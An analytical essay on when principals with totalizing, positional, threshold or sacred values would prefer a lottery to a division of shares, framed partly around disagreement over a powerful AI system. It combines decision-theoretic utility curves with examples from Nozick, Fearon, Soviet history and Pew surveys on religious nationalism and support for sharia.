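# Values that gain little from partial implementation: universalist visions, relative standing and sacred values

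## Shares, lotteries and the shape of a utility function

People who have to act together often want incompatible things. This is an old problem in politics and war, and it would also arise if a very capable AI system acted for many people who disagree about what it should do. A principal is any person or group whose wishes such a shared decision ought to serve. Principals who cannot agree have two simple options. They can split the resources, territory or people, so that each is guaranteed a share, from 0 to 1, to arrange as they want. Or they can hold a lottery with agreed chances, in which one principal gets the whole and the others get nothing.

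Splitting is appealing as long as a modest share gives everyone most of what they want. Three kinds of value may break that condition. People with totalizing values count their vision as largely unrealized until it holds everywhere or without rivals, as with a faith that aims to convert all of humanity. Positional values depend on how much one has compared with others, as when a family wants to be the richest in town. People with sacred values refuse to trade them for ordinary goods such as money, and might refuse any payment for a holy city. Whether any of these values breaks the condition depends on how much a part is worth relative to the whole, which decision theory can express exactly.

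### Why anyone would compromise

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) uses a hypothetical conflict to argue for compromise. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to cut that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitat is lost. The two sides race to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner imposes its values on everything. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, and victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each. Suppose the welfarists instead offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care least about (such as insects that no larger animal depends on), and to keep some copies of everything. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as victory. Both sides would then get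 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

The numbers are made up, but they show where the gain comes from. The sides care about different parts of the same world, so a concession can take less from one side than it gives the other. Each side can also address its most important concerns first, so the final steps to total victory add little.

Actual fighting adds another reason to settle, because it destroys part of what the parties are fighting over. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight despite this loss. In his example, two parties can agree on a division of $100, or each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any division from $31–$69 to $69–$31. Even if fighting cost nothing, both would prefer some divisions to fighting if they were risk-averse,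 meaning that they preferred a certain half to an even chance of all or nothing.

An agreed lottery doesn't destroy resources as a war does, so a split that is much better than a war can still be worse than a lottery. Whether the split is better than the lottery depends on how far the aims overlap and how much the principals value partial shares.

### Measuring the worth of a share

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure utility from choices between gambles. This avoids asking a principal to rate half the world from 0 to 1, a number with no clear meaning. The method sets the utility of nothing at 0 and of everything at 1. The principal then chooses between a guaranteed share s and a gamble that gives everything with probability q and nothing otherwise. The utility of s is the q at which the principal is indifferent. For example, a guaranteed half has a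 utility of 0.71 for a principal who is indifferent between it and a 71% chance of everything, and 0.25 for one who is indifferent at 25%.

The procedure yields consistent numbers if the principal's preferences obey a few axioms, which H. Orri Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* sets out. The principal can compare any two gambles; the comparisons do not run in circles; whatever two gambles have in common makes no difference to the choice between them; and no outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, rules a gamble out. Many people reject this last axiom, continuity, when asked whether they would risk death for £10, though they would cross a street to pick up a £10 note, which carries a small risk of death. If the axioms hold, the principal always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility, and the numbers form their utility function over shares.

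A standing complaint about this method, which Stefánsson reviews at length, is that it mixes what people value with how they feel about risk. Two people may agree that £100 is exactly twice as good as £50, yet one takes an even bet to win or lose £100 and the other refuses, because one likes gambling and the other hates it. The method records this as a difference in utility. That does little harm when the choice is between a split and a lottery, which is itself a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. But it matters to anyone who wants to infer the utility function from what people profess. A believer may sincerely hold that half a converted world is worth far less than half as much as a whole one, and still refuse to stake that half on a coin toss.

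Small bets are no better as evidence of the shape of a utility function. Stefánsson recounts the economist Matthew Rabin's calculation that someone who at every level of wealth turns down an even bet to lose $100 or win $105 must, if they maximise expected utility, also turn down an even bet to lose $2,000 or win any sum at all. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so the utility curve that governs people's choices over very large stakes is not what makes them refuse the small bet.

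### Concave, linear and convex

The utility function over shares can bend in either direction. It is concave if each extra bit of share adds less than the bit before, linear if each adds the same, and convex if each adds more. A convenient family covers all of these with a single number k:

u(s) = s^k

The function is concave when k is below 1, linear when k = 1 and convex when k is above 1. Half of everything is worth 0.71 of the whole at k = 1/2, 0.5 at k = 1, 0.25 at k = 2 and 0.125 at k = 3. Real people may not fit this family. Economists have long used curves that are concave over some ranges and convex over others to explain why people both gamble and insure their houses.

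Most writers treat concavity as the normal case. The online essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* explains that people carry out their best projects first, so what remains is worth less. Tomasik describes a convex agent who believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, and who would therefore prefer an even chance of all the matter in reach to a guaranteed half of it, but he thinks such agents are rare. Fearon compares a leader with convex preferences to a compulsive gambler and offers Hitler as a possible example. Both judgements are offhand, and neither writer had surveyed anyone. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run future, gives a reason to doubt that concavity will remain normal, because very rich people may turn to whichever of their wants loses value most slowly as resources grow,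 which would push utility functions from concave towards linear.

### The sum test

Suppose a principal has a chance p of winning the lottery. Its utility to them is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p. The certainty-equivalent share, written c, is the certain share they find exactly as good. So c^k = p, and therefore

c = p^(1/k)

A principal who gets less than their certainty-equivalent share, c, would rather have the lottery. Shares cannot add up to more than 1, so a split can leave everyone at least as well off as the lottery only if the principals' values of c sum to at most 1. If they do, such a split exists, because each principal can receive their c and any remainder can be distributed among them. This assumes that the same resources cannot serve two principals at once and that each cares only about their own share.

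With two principals and even chances, a few cases show how the test behaves.

| Principal A | Principal B | A needs | B needs | Sum | Does a split work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1/2 | k = 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Yes, with half left over |
| k = 1 | k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | A tie |
| k = 2 | k = 1/2 | 0.707 | 0.25 | 0.957 | Yes, narrowly |
| k = 3 | k = 1/2 | 0.794 | 0.25 | 1.044 | No |
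| k = 2 | k = 2 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 | No |

Both principals can prefer a split to a lottery even if one has a convex utility function, as long as the other's is concave enough. With k = 2 and k = 1/2, the convex principal must get at least 70.7%, which leaves at most 29.3% for the concave one, even though they have equal chances in the lottery. An even split would give the convex principal a utility of 0.25, half of what the lottery is worth to them. If the concave principal has k = 1/2, no split works for both once the other's k exceeds about 2.4.

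If every principal is concave or linear, each c is no larger than p and the chances sum to 1, so the test always favours some split. A similar result holds for larger groups. In a classic fair-division procedure for n people, a knife slides along a cake until somebody says that the piece so far is worth 1/n of the whole to them. That person takes the piece and leaves, and the rest carry on. Maccheroni and Marinacci (2001), in *How to cut a cake healthily*, proved that this procedure, first designed for people with linear valuations, works unchanged for people with concave ones. Each person gets a piece worth at least as much to them as a fair draw for the whole cake.

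Tomasik notes that a maximiser of paperclips and a maximiser of staples, both linear, are indifferent between a sure two-thirds to one-third division and the matching chances of winning everything. They can still gain by swapping different kinds of resources, for example if one needs iron-bearing planets and the other needs stars for energy. They can also gain from what Forethought calls hybrid goods, which serve two views with the same resources, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. Forethought is not hopeful that linear views with exacting demands can gain much this way, and gives the example of two worshippers of different gods, who have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Such overlap makes division more attractive, but it may not be enough. If it let two principals each have 60% of everything arranged to their liking, a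 pair with k = 2 would still refuse to divide, because each needs 70.7% to match an even chance of winning everything.

Losses from fighting make the test easier to pass in a similar way. The university lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* use the same power function for two nations with chances of victory of 40% and 60%, each of which loses a fifth of the value of total victory by going to war. Some peaceful settlement suits both nations at k = 1.5, but none does at k = 2. Without that loss, as in a peaceful lottery, no settlement suits both even at k = 1.5, because the nations would need shares of 54% and 71%, which add up to more than the whole.

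People can fail to settle even if their values aren't convex. In one case from the same notes, both nations have linear values and some settlement always suits both, but only one nation knows what war would cost it. Averaged over all possible odds and costs, war breaks out about 21% of the time, because the other nation demands too much. If the nations also hide their estimates of who would win, the figure rises to about 34%.

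### A hundred principals

With many principals, a small convex minority can make it impossible to find a split that satisfies everyone. Suppose 100 principals each have a 1% chance of winning everything. To do as well as in the lottery, a principal with k = 2 needs a share equal to the square root of 0.01, which is 10% of the whole, or ten times their chance of winning. A principal with k = 1/2 needs 0.01 squared, or 0.01%. If nine principals are convex and ninety-one are concave, they need 90% plus 0.91%, so a split can satisfy everyone with about 9% to spare. If ten are convex, they need the whole 100% and the ninety concave principals need another 0.9%, so no split can satisfy everyone.

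The number of convex principals a split can satisfy depends on how convex their utility is. At k = 1.5 each needs 4.6%, so a split can satisfy at most twenty-one. At k = 3 each needs 21.5%, and the limit falls to four. A split therefore fails if a quarter of the group is mildly convex, but can still work if three or four people are severely convex. An estimate of how extreme such values are is of little use without an estimate of how many people hold them. At k = 2 the limit grows only with the square root of the group's size, from nine in a group of a hundred to 999 in a group of a million, or about 0.1%.

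The calculation assumes that every convex principal wants something different. The problem comes from convex visions that exclude one another, and it shrinks when people share a vision. If ten of the hundred share one, each of them is content when any of them wins. They have a joint chance of 10% and need 31.6% between them, whereas ten people with separate visions would need everything. Even ninety-nine people with k = 2 and a common vision leave room for one concave outsider. Two rival blocs of thirty, however, need 54.8% each, which adds up to more than 100%.

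The test is strict because it requires that nobody prefer the lottery. Under an equal split of the hundred shares, a principal with k = 1/2 gets a utility of 0.1, ten times the lottery's expected utility, while a principal with k = 2 gets a hundredth of the lottery's expected utility. Ninety people who gain tenfold from the split may well think the objections of ten others a poor reason to gamble everything. They may also look for a mixture, such as a split in which the convex principals take part of their share as lottery tickets.

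### Thresholds and all-or-nothing values

With a threshold value, any share below some level t is worth nothing, and any share of t or more is worth the full amount. A group that wants a homeland large enough to sustain its language might value territory in roughly this way. No share is exactly as good as the lottery to such a principal, since every share is worth either 0 or 1, but the smallest share they will accept is t, whether their chance in the draw is 1% or 99%. A split can satisfy several such principals if their thresholds add up to no more than 100%, so two who each need 40% can split, but two who each need 60% cannot, whatever their chances. Among a hundred principals with equal chances, a split can satisfy forty-nine who need 2% each if the other fifty-one have k = 1/2.

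A threshold therefore doesn't by itself stop someone from gaining from a split. Tomasik describes an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, or a few for backup. Her threshold is tiny on a cosmic scale, and she gains more from a split than almost anybody because it turns a very small chance of getting what she wants into near certainty.

An all-or-nothing value is the extreme case in which t = 1 and any share short of the whole is worth nothing. The power function approaches this case as k grows. A principal with an even chance of winning needs a 93% share to give up the lottery when k = 10, and 99% when k = 100. One all-or-nothing principal among a hundred is enough to fail the test, because that principal needs the whole and the other ninety-nine each want something in return for giving up their chance of winning.

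All-or-nothing values are easy to confuse with indivisible objects. Someone who loses an indivisible object will usually accept compensation in some other form, but no part of the whole can compensate a principal with an all-or-nothing value over everything there is to share. The Spanish throne was an indivisible object, since only one prince could sit on it, and a quarrel over which one set off the Franco-Prussian war. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because the parties can pay each other, link the dispute to some other matter or take turns. If they can do none of these, they can still draw lots, as Mafia families have done over construction contracts.

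### What the others do with their shares

So far each principal has cared only about their own share. Many people also care about what others do with theirs, and this can make a split a poor outcome even for a principal whose utility is concave in their own share.

Whether disliking a rival's share makes a principal prefer a gamble to a split depends on the form the dislike takes. Suppose a principal with k = 1/2 faces one rival at even odds, and loses an amount h, on the same scale, in proportion to the share the rival gets. With h = 1, a complete victory for the rival is as bad as her own victory is good, and her certainty-equivalent share rises from 25% to 38%. However large h becomes, that share stays below her 50% chance of winning. A dislike proportional to the rival's share lowers the value of the lottery and of an even split by the same amount, so it can never make her prefer the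 lottery to an even split.

Suppose instead that she loses the full h as soon as the rival has any share, because she objects to the practice existing anywhere. The lottery is worth (1 − h)/2 to her, and a share s is worth √s − h. These are equal when s = ((1 + h)/2)². At h = 0.5 she needs 56% to do as well as in the lottery, so two such principals cannot both do as well from a split. At h = 1 she needs the whole, as if her value were all-or-nothing.

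The remedy is different, though, because this principal needs her rival to stop doing one thing and does not need more territory. Tomasik compares the situation to pollution. Factions that want to prevent suffering can give up some of their stars and planets if factions that want to run computations involving suffering promise to use slightly less efficient methods that avoid it. A principal who cares this much about other people's conduct is also open to blackmail. Forethought describes someone who does not care about animals threatening to mistreat a great many of them unless someone who does care hands over resources, and admits that the possibility of such threats could undo much of the gain from trade. Preventing them would take an enforceable rule about what nobody may do with their share, because larger shares for either side would not help.

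## Religious and political visions meant for everyone

If a vision counts as largely unrealized until it holds everywhere or without rivals, then any share s short of the whole is worth much less than s to its holder. Wanting everyone to join doesn't make a value totalizing. A holder with k = 1/2 wants that too, but she has 95% of the value once 90% of people have joined. (Shares in this section are mostly shares of people, because preachers and revolutionaries tend to count people rather than acres.)

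Wanting a vision to spread everywhere is different from wanting it to have no rivals. If a community lived by its vision on one continent and the rest of the planet were uninhabited, someone who only objects to rivals would be fully satisfied, but someone who wants the vision to fill the world would still lack most of what she wants.

### Nozick's three utopians

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a society of many communities. People can found a community on any plan they like, join one that will have them, or leave, and nobody may force others into theirs. Nozick calls this arrangement a framework for utopia and considers how three kinds of utopians would respond to it. Existential utopians want a particular kind of community for themselves and anyone drawn to it, and don't mind if others live differently. Missionary utopians hope to persuade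 everyone to live in one kind of community but will not force them. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone to live in one kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, existential utopians embrace the framework, missionaries support it less heartily, and imperialists oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them.

An existential utopian needs only one living example of her vision, so her value has a very low threshold. If five thousand people can keep such a community going, she needs less than a millionth of humanity, and a guarantee of that many is at least as good for her as any gamble on getting everyone.

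A missionary who values each convert equally, but doesn't count people who were forced to join, has limited use for control of everything. Suppose he would persuade 30% of humanity if he could preach everywhere, and 40% if he also controlled every school and newspaper. With an even chance of gaining control, and a rival who would ban his preaching if he lost, he would persuade 20% on average. A division of territory that lets him preach on both sides of the border would get him 30%. He needs a settlement to give him access to other people's territory, and a tolerant rival loses little by granting it.

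Nozick defines imperialists by their willingness to use force, which does not determine how much they value partial success. A conqueror may value each province he converts equally, which would make his values as linear as any missionary's. In a 1978 essay, Nozick noted that about 6% of Israeli adults had chosen to live in kibbutzim, the country's socialist communes, and speculated that socialists are tempted to impose their vision because they sense that few people will volunteer. Even if he is right, each extra person may still count the same to them. In *Subversive Innovation*, Borders guesses that most politically engaged people are imperialists in Nozick's sense. He offers only anecdotes from the media, and even a good survey of people's willingness to use force would not show how much they value partial success.

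In *The framework for utopia*, Ralf Bader shows that Nozick's framework has some room for imperialists, contrary to a common reading. They may found a community, run it on their own principles, and wish that everyone else lived the same way. The framework only stops them from acting on that wish. It can therefore fully satisfy their preferences about their own community, but not those about other people's. Bader points out that the same is true of missionaries, who would also prefer a world in which everyone agreed with them. He sets such preferences aside because people's wishes about one another's lives cannot all be satisfied at once. But his test is whether a preference is completely satisfied, whereas the choice between a split and a lottery depends on how much is lost when it isn't.

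### From "for everyone" to "worth little until everyone"

The case for treating universal visions as totalizing has three steps:

1. The vision is right for all people.
2. So its value lies in everyone's adopting it.
3. So adoption by only some people is worth little.

Nozick would have rejected the opening premise, because he found it incredible that one society could be best for everybody. Essential Scholars (2023), a series of introductions to political thinkers, summarises his view that utopian authors are so sure of their own vision that they overlook how much people differ. He also asks readers to picture cavemen designing the best possible society for all time. A believer who admits that she might be as mistaken as they would be has a reason to want other communities to exist, since she may learn from them. But many believers admit no such doubt, and the argument has to be tested on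 them.

The premise that a way of life is "right for all people" does not show that partial adoption is worth little. The phrase can mean that each person is better off living this way, or that the world is better once everyone does. Partial adoption is worth little only under the second meaning, and the premise supports only the first.

An abolitionist in a country with a million enslaved people believes that slavery is wrong for everyone, without exception. She can either free 500,000 people for certain or take an even chance of freeing all of them. If she values each person's freedom equally, the two options are equally good, and she would choose the certain one if it freed even one more person. If she valued only complete abolition, she would choose the even chance over certain freedom for 990,000 people, which would be hard to justify to them. A missionary who believes that each conversion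 saves a soul also has reason to value partial success.

Linear universalists can easily look more absolute than they are. An abolitionist with linear values cares as much about freeing the next slave when 90% are free as she did about freeing the first, so she keeps campaigning and never says that enough people are free. Her values can be linear even if she thinks slavery is evil and not merely the absence of a good. If each free person adds 1 to her total and each slave subtracts 3, the total rises by 4 with every person freed.

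None of this makes her keen to compromise, but she has no reason to insist on gambling either. The argument from universal scope to convexity needs a further premise explaining why the good of those who have adopted the vision depends on what everyone else does.

### Four reasons a part might be worth little

Some visions describe a whole society or the whole world. A society in which half the people own the workplaces of the other half is not half classless. If the vision describes a society, one country can realize it completely, so its holder has a threshold value that a split may easily satisfy. If it describes the world, as the hope for universal peace does, it can be fully realized only across the whole world. Even then there are usually degrees, because a world with two wars is nearer to peace than a world with twenty.

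A rival's survival can also endanger the vision. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an online essay on movements that combine dogmatic certainty, hatred of outsiders and a readiness for violence, argues that people believe such movements' threats more readily than their promises. Finland and the Soviet Union went to war in 1939 partly because the Finns could not trust Moscow to stop at the territory it was asking for. Two years later Germany invaded the Soviet Union in breach of their non-aggression pact.

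Fear of this kind can make a linear or concave curve convex. Suppose a community beside a hostile rival survives with a probability equal to its share, and keeps that share if it survives. If its values are linear, the expected value of a share s is s × s, which is the curve for k = 2. A community with k = 1/2 would accept 25% behind a secure border in place of an even chance of the whole, but beside the rival it needs 63%. Two such neighbours can't both have 63%, so fear alone can prevent a split between people whose values are concave.

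Besides facing invasion, a community may lose members to a more attractive society next door. Some regimes, including North Korea and wartime Nazi Germany, have kept people in by force. A border that keeps invaders out is not enough to protect a community that would collapse if its members could leave. Nozick's framework would not protect it either, because it lets anyone leave.

Other believers hold that rivals defile the world merely by existing. The summary of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes "fussy" preferences, under which almost every possible arrangement of matter is immoral, including arrangements full of flourishing. Someone who minds the existence of any rival as much as he values complete victory will prefer an even chance of complete victory to any certain share short of it. Separating him from his rivals doesn't help, since he objects to their existence.

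Finally, a vision may need a critical mass. A church needs enough families to train clergy and find marriage partners, and a planned economy may need its own steel, oil and grain. The value achieved then rises steeply with the vision's reach up to some threshold, and more slowly beyond it. The threshold is often far short of the whole world, and it is lower if the community can trade for what it lacks.

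| Reason for wanting the whole | Kind of reason | Do secure borders remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The vision describes a whole society | Intrinsic | No, but one society is enough |
| The vision describes the whole world | Intrinsic | No |
| A surviving rival threatens it | Instrumental | Yes, if members also want to stay |
| Rivals defile the world by existing | Intrinsic | No |
| It needs a critical mass | Instrumental | Not alone, but numbers or trade do |

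The distinction between intrinsic and instrumental reasons matters because the instrumental ones may weaken in the future. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break, so that rivals would no longer have to trust each other. According to the essay on fanaticism, advanced technology or settlement in space could plausibly favour defenders and let weak communities hold out against much stronger ones, although the essay also raises the concern that hostile neighbours would bring a lasting risk of war. In a forum discussion of fanaticism, David Althaus adds that in a world of abundance, people may disagree less about how to create jobs or lower prices and more about ultimate ends. If so, the remaining disputes would be ones that secure borders cannot settle.

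### World revolution, the caliphate, rights, farms and the Amish

In the 1920s the Soviet leadership quarrelled over whether a universal vision could succeed in one country. Trotsky held that Russia, poor and isolated, could begin to build socialism but could not complete it without revolutions in richer countries, whose industry it needed. Stalin replied that Russia could build socialism with its own resources, but that it would not be safe from foreign intervention until revolutions had succeeded in at least several other countries. Trotsky's concern was largely that Russia lacked the critical mass for socialism, while Stalin's was foreign attack. If Soviet Russia had had Germany's industry and a frontier no one could breach, both concerns would have given it much less reason to need a world revolution. It would still have had reason to care about workers abroad, but a socialist can value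 the liberation of each worker separately, as an abolitionist can value the freeing of each slave.

A universal caliphate looks like a better candidate for a totalizing value. The essay on fanaticism names Osama bin Laden and ISIS, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, among those who sought a global one. A caliph in their sense claims authority over all Muslims, so a second caliph contradicts the claim however small his territory. ISIS also murdered other Muslims whom it judged insufficiently pious, which suggests it saw their dissent as defilement. Yet ISIS proclaimed its caliphate when it held only parts of two countries, and tens of thousands of people travelled from more than eighty countries to join. They evidently thought a partial caliphate was worth a great deal. The older tradition also allows compromise. Classical Muslim jurists wrote rules for truces with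 states outside Muslim rule, and allowed Christian and Jewish subjects to keep their religion in return for a tax.

Human rights are also meant for everyone, but their defenders seldom think of themselves as wanting the whole world. The value of protecting these rights is close to linear, because a prisoner released in one country is no less free when another country still tortures. Defenders object to what others do with their shares and would be appalled by a settlement that gave a torturer half the world, but they would not prefer a lottery that might give him all of it. In practice, strong liberal states often leave abusive ones alone. The essay on fanaticism attributes this to indifference, cost and a norm of national sovereignty that it considers mostly beneficial.

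Universal rights are also a thin vision, because a community can respect them and still arrange nearly everything else as it likes. The natural compromise is therefore a rule that applies to every share, such as a guaranteed right to leave. Anyone whose vision depends on holding people against their will must reject that rule. Bader makes a similar point about Nozick's framework, which lets people choose their community but is forced on those who would have preferred a different framework. A liberal order is in this respect like other universal visions, though it leaves far more room for its rivals.

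Most campaigners against animal farming want a ban that applies to everybody, but the natural measure of their success is the number of animals spared. The essay on fanaticism puts the number killed on factory farms in the hundreds of billions a year, and closing half the farms would spare roughly half the animals, whichever country the farms are in. Campaigners can also pay for gradual progress. Forethought gives the example of paying a shop to discount alternatives to animal products, which would be pointless for someone who valued only a total ban. Some people may still feel that even one remaining slaughterhouse is intolerable. One test is to offer them a choice between closing 99% of farms for certain and an even chance of closing them all. Anyone who chooses the 99% does not hold an all-or-nothing value, even if they call themselves an absolutist.

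Some separatists hold a universal creed without wanting everyone to live as they do. The Amish share the Christian faith, which is meant for all humanity, but they rarely seek converts to their own way of life, which includes doing without mains electricity. Essential Scholars uses them as its example of a community that has every right to choose a life most outsiders would think worse. According to Anabaptist Historians' *Utopian imaginations*, the related Mennonites have often expressed their wish for communal harmony as a wish for a place to live it. Outsiders can make such a life impossible without invading. When laws in the United States kept Amish children in school beyond the eighth grade, the Amish needed an exemption, not more land. They had to go to court, and the Supreme Court exempted them in 1972.

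### Does moderation only reflect weakness?

Sceptics can argue, with some justification, that the Amish settle for a few valleys because they have no hope of getting more, and that anyone with a universal vision would take the world if they could. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years, but their pact does not show that either was content with half of Poland.

The sum test already allows for weakness because it includes a principal's chance of winning. Suppose a sect gives up a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning everything for a valley with a hundred-thousandth of the world's people. With k = 2 it would have held out for 3.2% of the world or, if its value were linear, for 0.1%. By settling for so little, its members show that they value the first small share far out of proportion to its size. But real sects rarely face that choice. Usually the alternative is being crushed, and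 a sect that accepts the valley can still hope for the world. A weak party's settlement is good evidence about its values only if the settlement binds it later and the alternative was a peaceful lottery.

How a group behaves when it is strong is also some evidence about its values, though less than the sceptic supposes. The Quakers who governed colonial Pennsylvania believed that there was something of God in every person, and they let other denominations worship freely. So at least some universalists do not use their power to make everyone conform. But expanding when strong doesn't show that a group's value is convex, because anyone who prefers more to less, including a holder with k = 1/2, will take additional territory if they can do so without giving anything up. A group can also want the whole without having a vision. Commenters on the fanaticism essay give the example of the Mongols,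 who conquered much of Eurasia and tolerated the religions they found there.

Refusing a large, secure share in order to gamble on everything would be evidence that a believer gains little from partial implementation, but it could also come from overconfidence, since believers often overrate their chances. ISIS had a budget of perhaps $2 billion when it went to war against a coalition backed by the United States, and the essay on fanaticism notes that religious fanatics often expect God to be on their side. A believer who values each share of the world in proportion to its size, and who puts his chance of victory at 90%, will demand 90% of the world. If his real chance is 50%, his rivals will wrongly conclude that he cares only about getting everything, when he has only misjudged his odds.

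## How many people want their vision applied to everyone

Opinion surveys ask people what they want but seldom what they would give up to get it. If someone could ask for everything without giving anything up and asks for only a part, the rest is worth little to them, and their value is not totalizing. If they ask for everything, their value might be totalizing, but a person with k = 1/2 would also ask for everything, since more is better than less. Surveys can therefore set an upper limit on how many people hold totalizing values more easily than they can count them.

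### Religious nationalists

Silver, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World*, report on a survey of nearly 55,000 people that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran in 36 countries in the first half of 2024. It included four questions about each country's historically predominant religion:

- How important is belonging to this religion to being truly Indonesian, American and so on?
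- How important is it that the national leader shares your religious beliefs?
- How much influence should the religion's sacred text have on the country's laws?
- If the text conflicts with the will of the people, which should have more influence?

The researchers count people as religious nationalists only if they belong to the religion and take a strongly religious position on all four questions. In Turkey, this means a Muslim who thinks being Muslim is very important to being truly Turkish and who thinks it very important that the president share their beliefs. They must also want the Quran to have at least a fair amount of influence on the law and to prevail over the will of the people.

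Pew asked all four questions in 35 countries, and religious nationalists are not a majority in any of them. They make up fewer than 1% of adults in Germany and Sweden, 6% in the United States, 17% in Peru, 32% in Kenya, 45% in Bangladesh and 46% in Indonesia. They are at least a tenth of adults in 13 of the 17 middle-income countries and in none of the 18 high-income ones.

The definition is strict, so many more people meet one part of it than meet all of it. In the United States, 49% of adults want the Bible to have at least some influence on the law, and 13% want the federal government to declare Christianity the official religion. Among American religious nationalists, 53% want such a declaration, while another 40% would have the government promote Christian values without one. Many of the most committed respondents therefore don't ask for the fullest version of their vision, even when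 they would give up nothing by asking. The 6% also broadly share a vision, so they don't count separately towards the limit of nine strongly convex people in a hundred.

People can also want their own scripture to have influence while accepting another's. In Nigeria, 59% of Muslims want the Quran to have a great deal of influence on the law, and 36% want the same for the Bible. Among Nigerian Christians, 44% want this for the Bible and 17% for the Quran. In India, 26% of Muslims want Hindu teachings to have a great deal of influence on the law. People who thought a rival faith's presence defiled the country would be very unlikely to answer this way.

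Religious nationalism is a claim on one country, so a Muslim who wants Indonesia to be Muslim and a Hindu who wants India to be Hindu can both get what they want. If the world were divided up, Indonesia's religious nationalists could be satisfied with Indonesia, which has about 3.5% of the world's people. Their conflict is mainly with Indonesians who disagree with them, because both groups have a claim on the same country. The index does not show whether they would also like other countries to become Muslim.

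Silver and colleagues also report how many people want religious law to be the official law for members of their own religion. About nine in ten Muslims in Bangladesh, Indonesia and Malaysia favour making sharia, or Islamic law, official for Muslims. So do about three-quarters of Nigerian Muslims, 46% of Israeli Muslims and 32% of Turkish Muslims. In Israel, about a third of Jews favour making halakha, or Jewish law, the state law for Jews. Because the question covers only the respondent's own religion, a yes is not evidence that the respondent wants to impose religious law on others.

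Support for religious law that binds only one's own group can still be evidence of a wish to rule unwilling members of that group. About nine in ten of Israel's strictly observant Jews (the Haredi and Dati groups) favour making halakha state law for Jews. Among secular (Hiloni) Jews, 4% favour it and 70% strongly oppose it. Almost half of Turkish Muslims strongly oppose making sharia the official law for Muslims. A settlement that let each religion govern all its members would put these people under the rule of the most devout. They would do better under one that let each religious community govern only those who chose to join it.

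### Law for everyone or for Muslims only

Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* (2013) draws on more than 38,000 interviews in 39 countries. Interviewers asked Muslims directly about outsiders, but first asked whether sharia should be the official law of their country. In the median country of each region, support was 84% in South Asia, 77% in Southeast Asia, 74% in the Middle East and North Africa, 64% in sub-Saharan Africa, 18% in Southern and Eastern Europe and 12% in Central Asia.

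In 21 of the countries, interviewers then asked the supporters whether sharia should apply to all citizens or only to Muslims. In every region where they asked this, the median share of supporters who would apply it only to Muslims was at least 51%. The share who would apply it to all citizens reached 50% in only five countries: Egypt (74%), Kyrgyzstan (62%), Afghanistan (61%), Jordan (58%) and Indonesia (50%). It was 38% in Iraq, 34% in Pakistan, 29% in Morocco and 19% in Kazakhstan.

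These percentages cover only Muslims who want official sharia. Multiplying the percentages for the two questions gives the share of all Muslims in a country who want religious law for everyone. The last column of the table gives the share of sharia supporters who also favour the death penalty for people who leave Islam.

| Country | Want official sharia | Supporters who would apply it to everyone | All Muslims who want it for everyone | Supporters who favour death for leaving Islam |
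|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 99% | 61% | 60% | 79% |
| Egypt | 74% | 74% | 55% | 86% |
| Indonesia | 72% | 50% | 36% | 18% |
| Pakistan | 84% | 34% | 29% | 76% |
| Thailand (Muslim areas only) | 77% | 24% | 18% | 27% |
| Kazakhstan | 10% | 19% | 2% | 4% |

Pakistan shows that people can believe their religion is the only true one without wanting its law applied to everyone. Pew Research Center's *New Pew Research Study Examines Social and Political Attitudes of Muslims Worldwide* reports that in all but a handful of the 39 countries, a majority of Muslims say Islam is the one true faith leading to eternal life in heaven. Yet most Pakistani supporters of sharia would apply it only to Muslims. Three-quarters of Pakistani Muslims also say that non-Muslims in their country are very free to practise their religion, and 96% of those who say so think this is a good thing. Pakistan's minorities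 may not agree that they are free, but the answers are evidence of what the majority thinks it wants.

The last column makes Pakistan look less accommodating. Someone who would leave Christians alone but execute a Muslim for converting to Christianity accepts his vision governing only part of the population, provided nobody can leave that part. He would therefore have to reject a guaranteed right to leave. Indonesia has the opposite pattern. Half of its sharia supporters would apply the law to everyone, but fewer than one in five favour executing people who leave Islam. So ruling outsiders and keeping insiders are different demands, and an offer that meets one may do nothing to meet the other.

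Although 55% of Egyptian Muslims want sharia for everyone, probably far fewer hold a totalizing value. Most modern states apply most of their laws to all citizens, and a secular liberal would also say that everyone should be subject to the same criminal code. Respondents who answered "all citizens" may have been expressing this ordinary view of law. Supporters of sharia were also generally most comfortable with applying it to family and property disputes, and in most regions fewer wanted its severe criminal punishments. A person who wants one set of inheritance rules for the whole country may still think it much better for the rules to cover 90% of people than none.

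Pew Research Center found no consistent link across 15 countries between Muslims' support for sharia and the view that suicide bombing and similar attacks on civilians are at least sometimes justified in defence of Islam. Sharia supporters were significantly more likely than other Muslims to hold this view in Egypt, Kosovo and Tunisia, and significantly less likely in Bangladesh. This is indirect evidence about willingness to gamble, because violence is a risky way of trying to get more than one has, and people who care only about complete victory might be expected to approve of it more readily. But the question is about defending Islam from its enemies, and someone could reject attacks on civilians and still fight a conventional war for complete victory.

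The interviews outside sub-Saharan Africa date from 2011 and 2012, just after Egyptians overthrew Hosni Mubarak and before the army removed his elected successor, so opinion may have changed since. In Turkey, 12% of Muslims wanted official sharia in the older survey and 32% in the 2024 one. But the newer question specified that the law would be for Muslims, which is easier to accept, so the wording may explain some or all of the rise.

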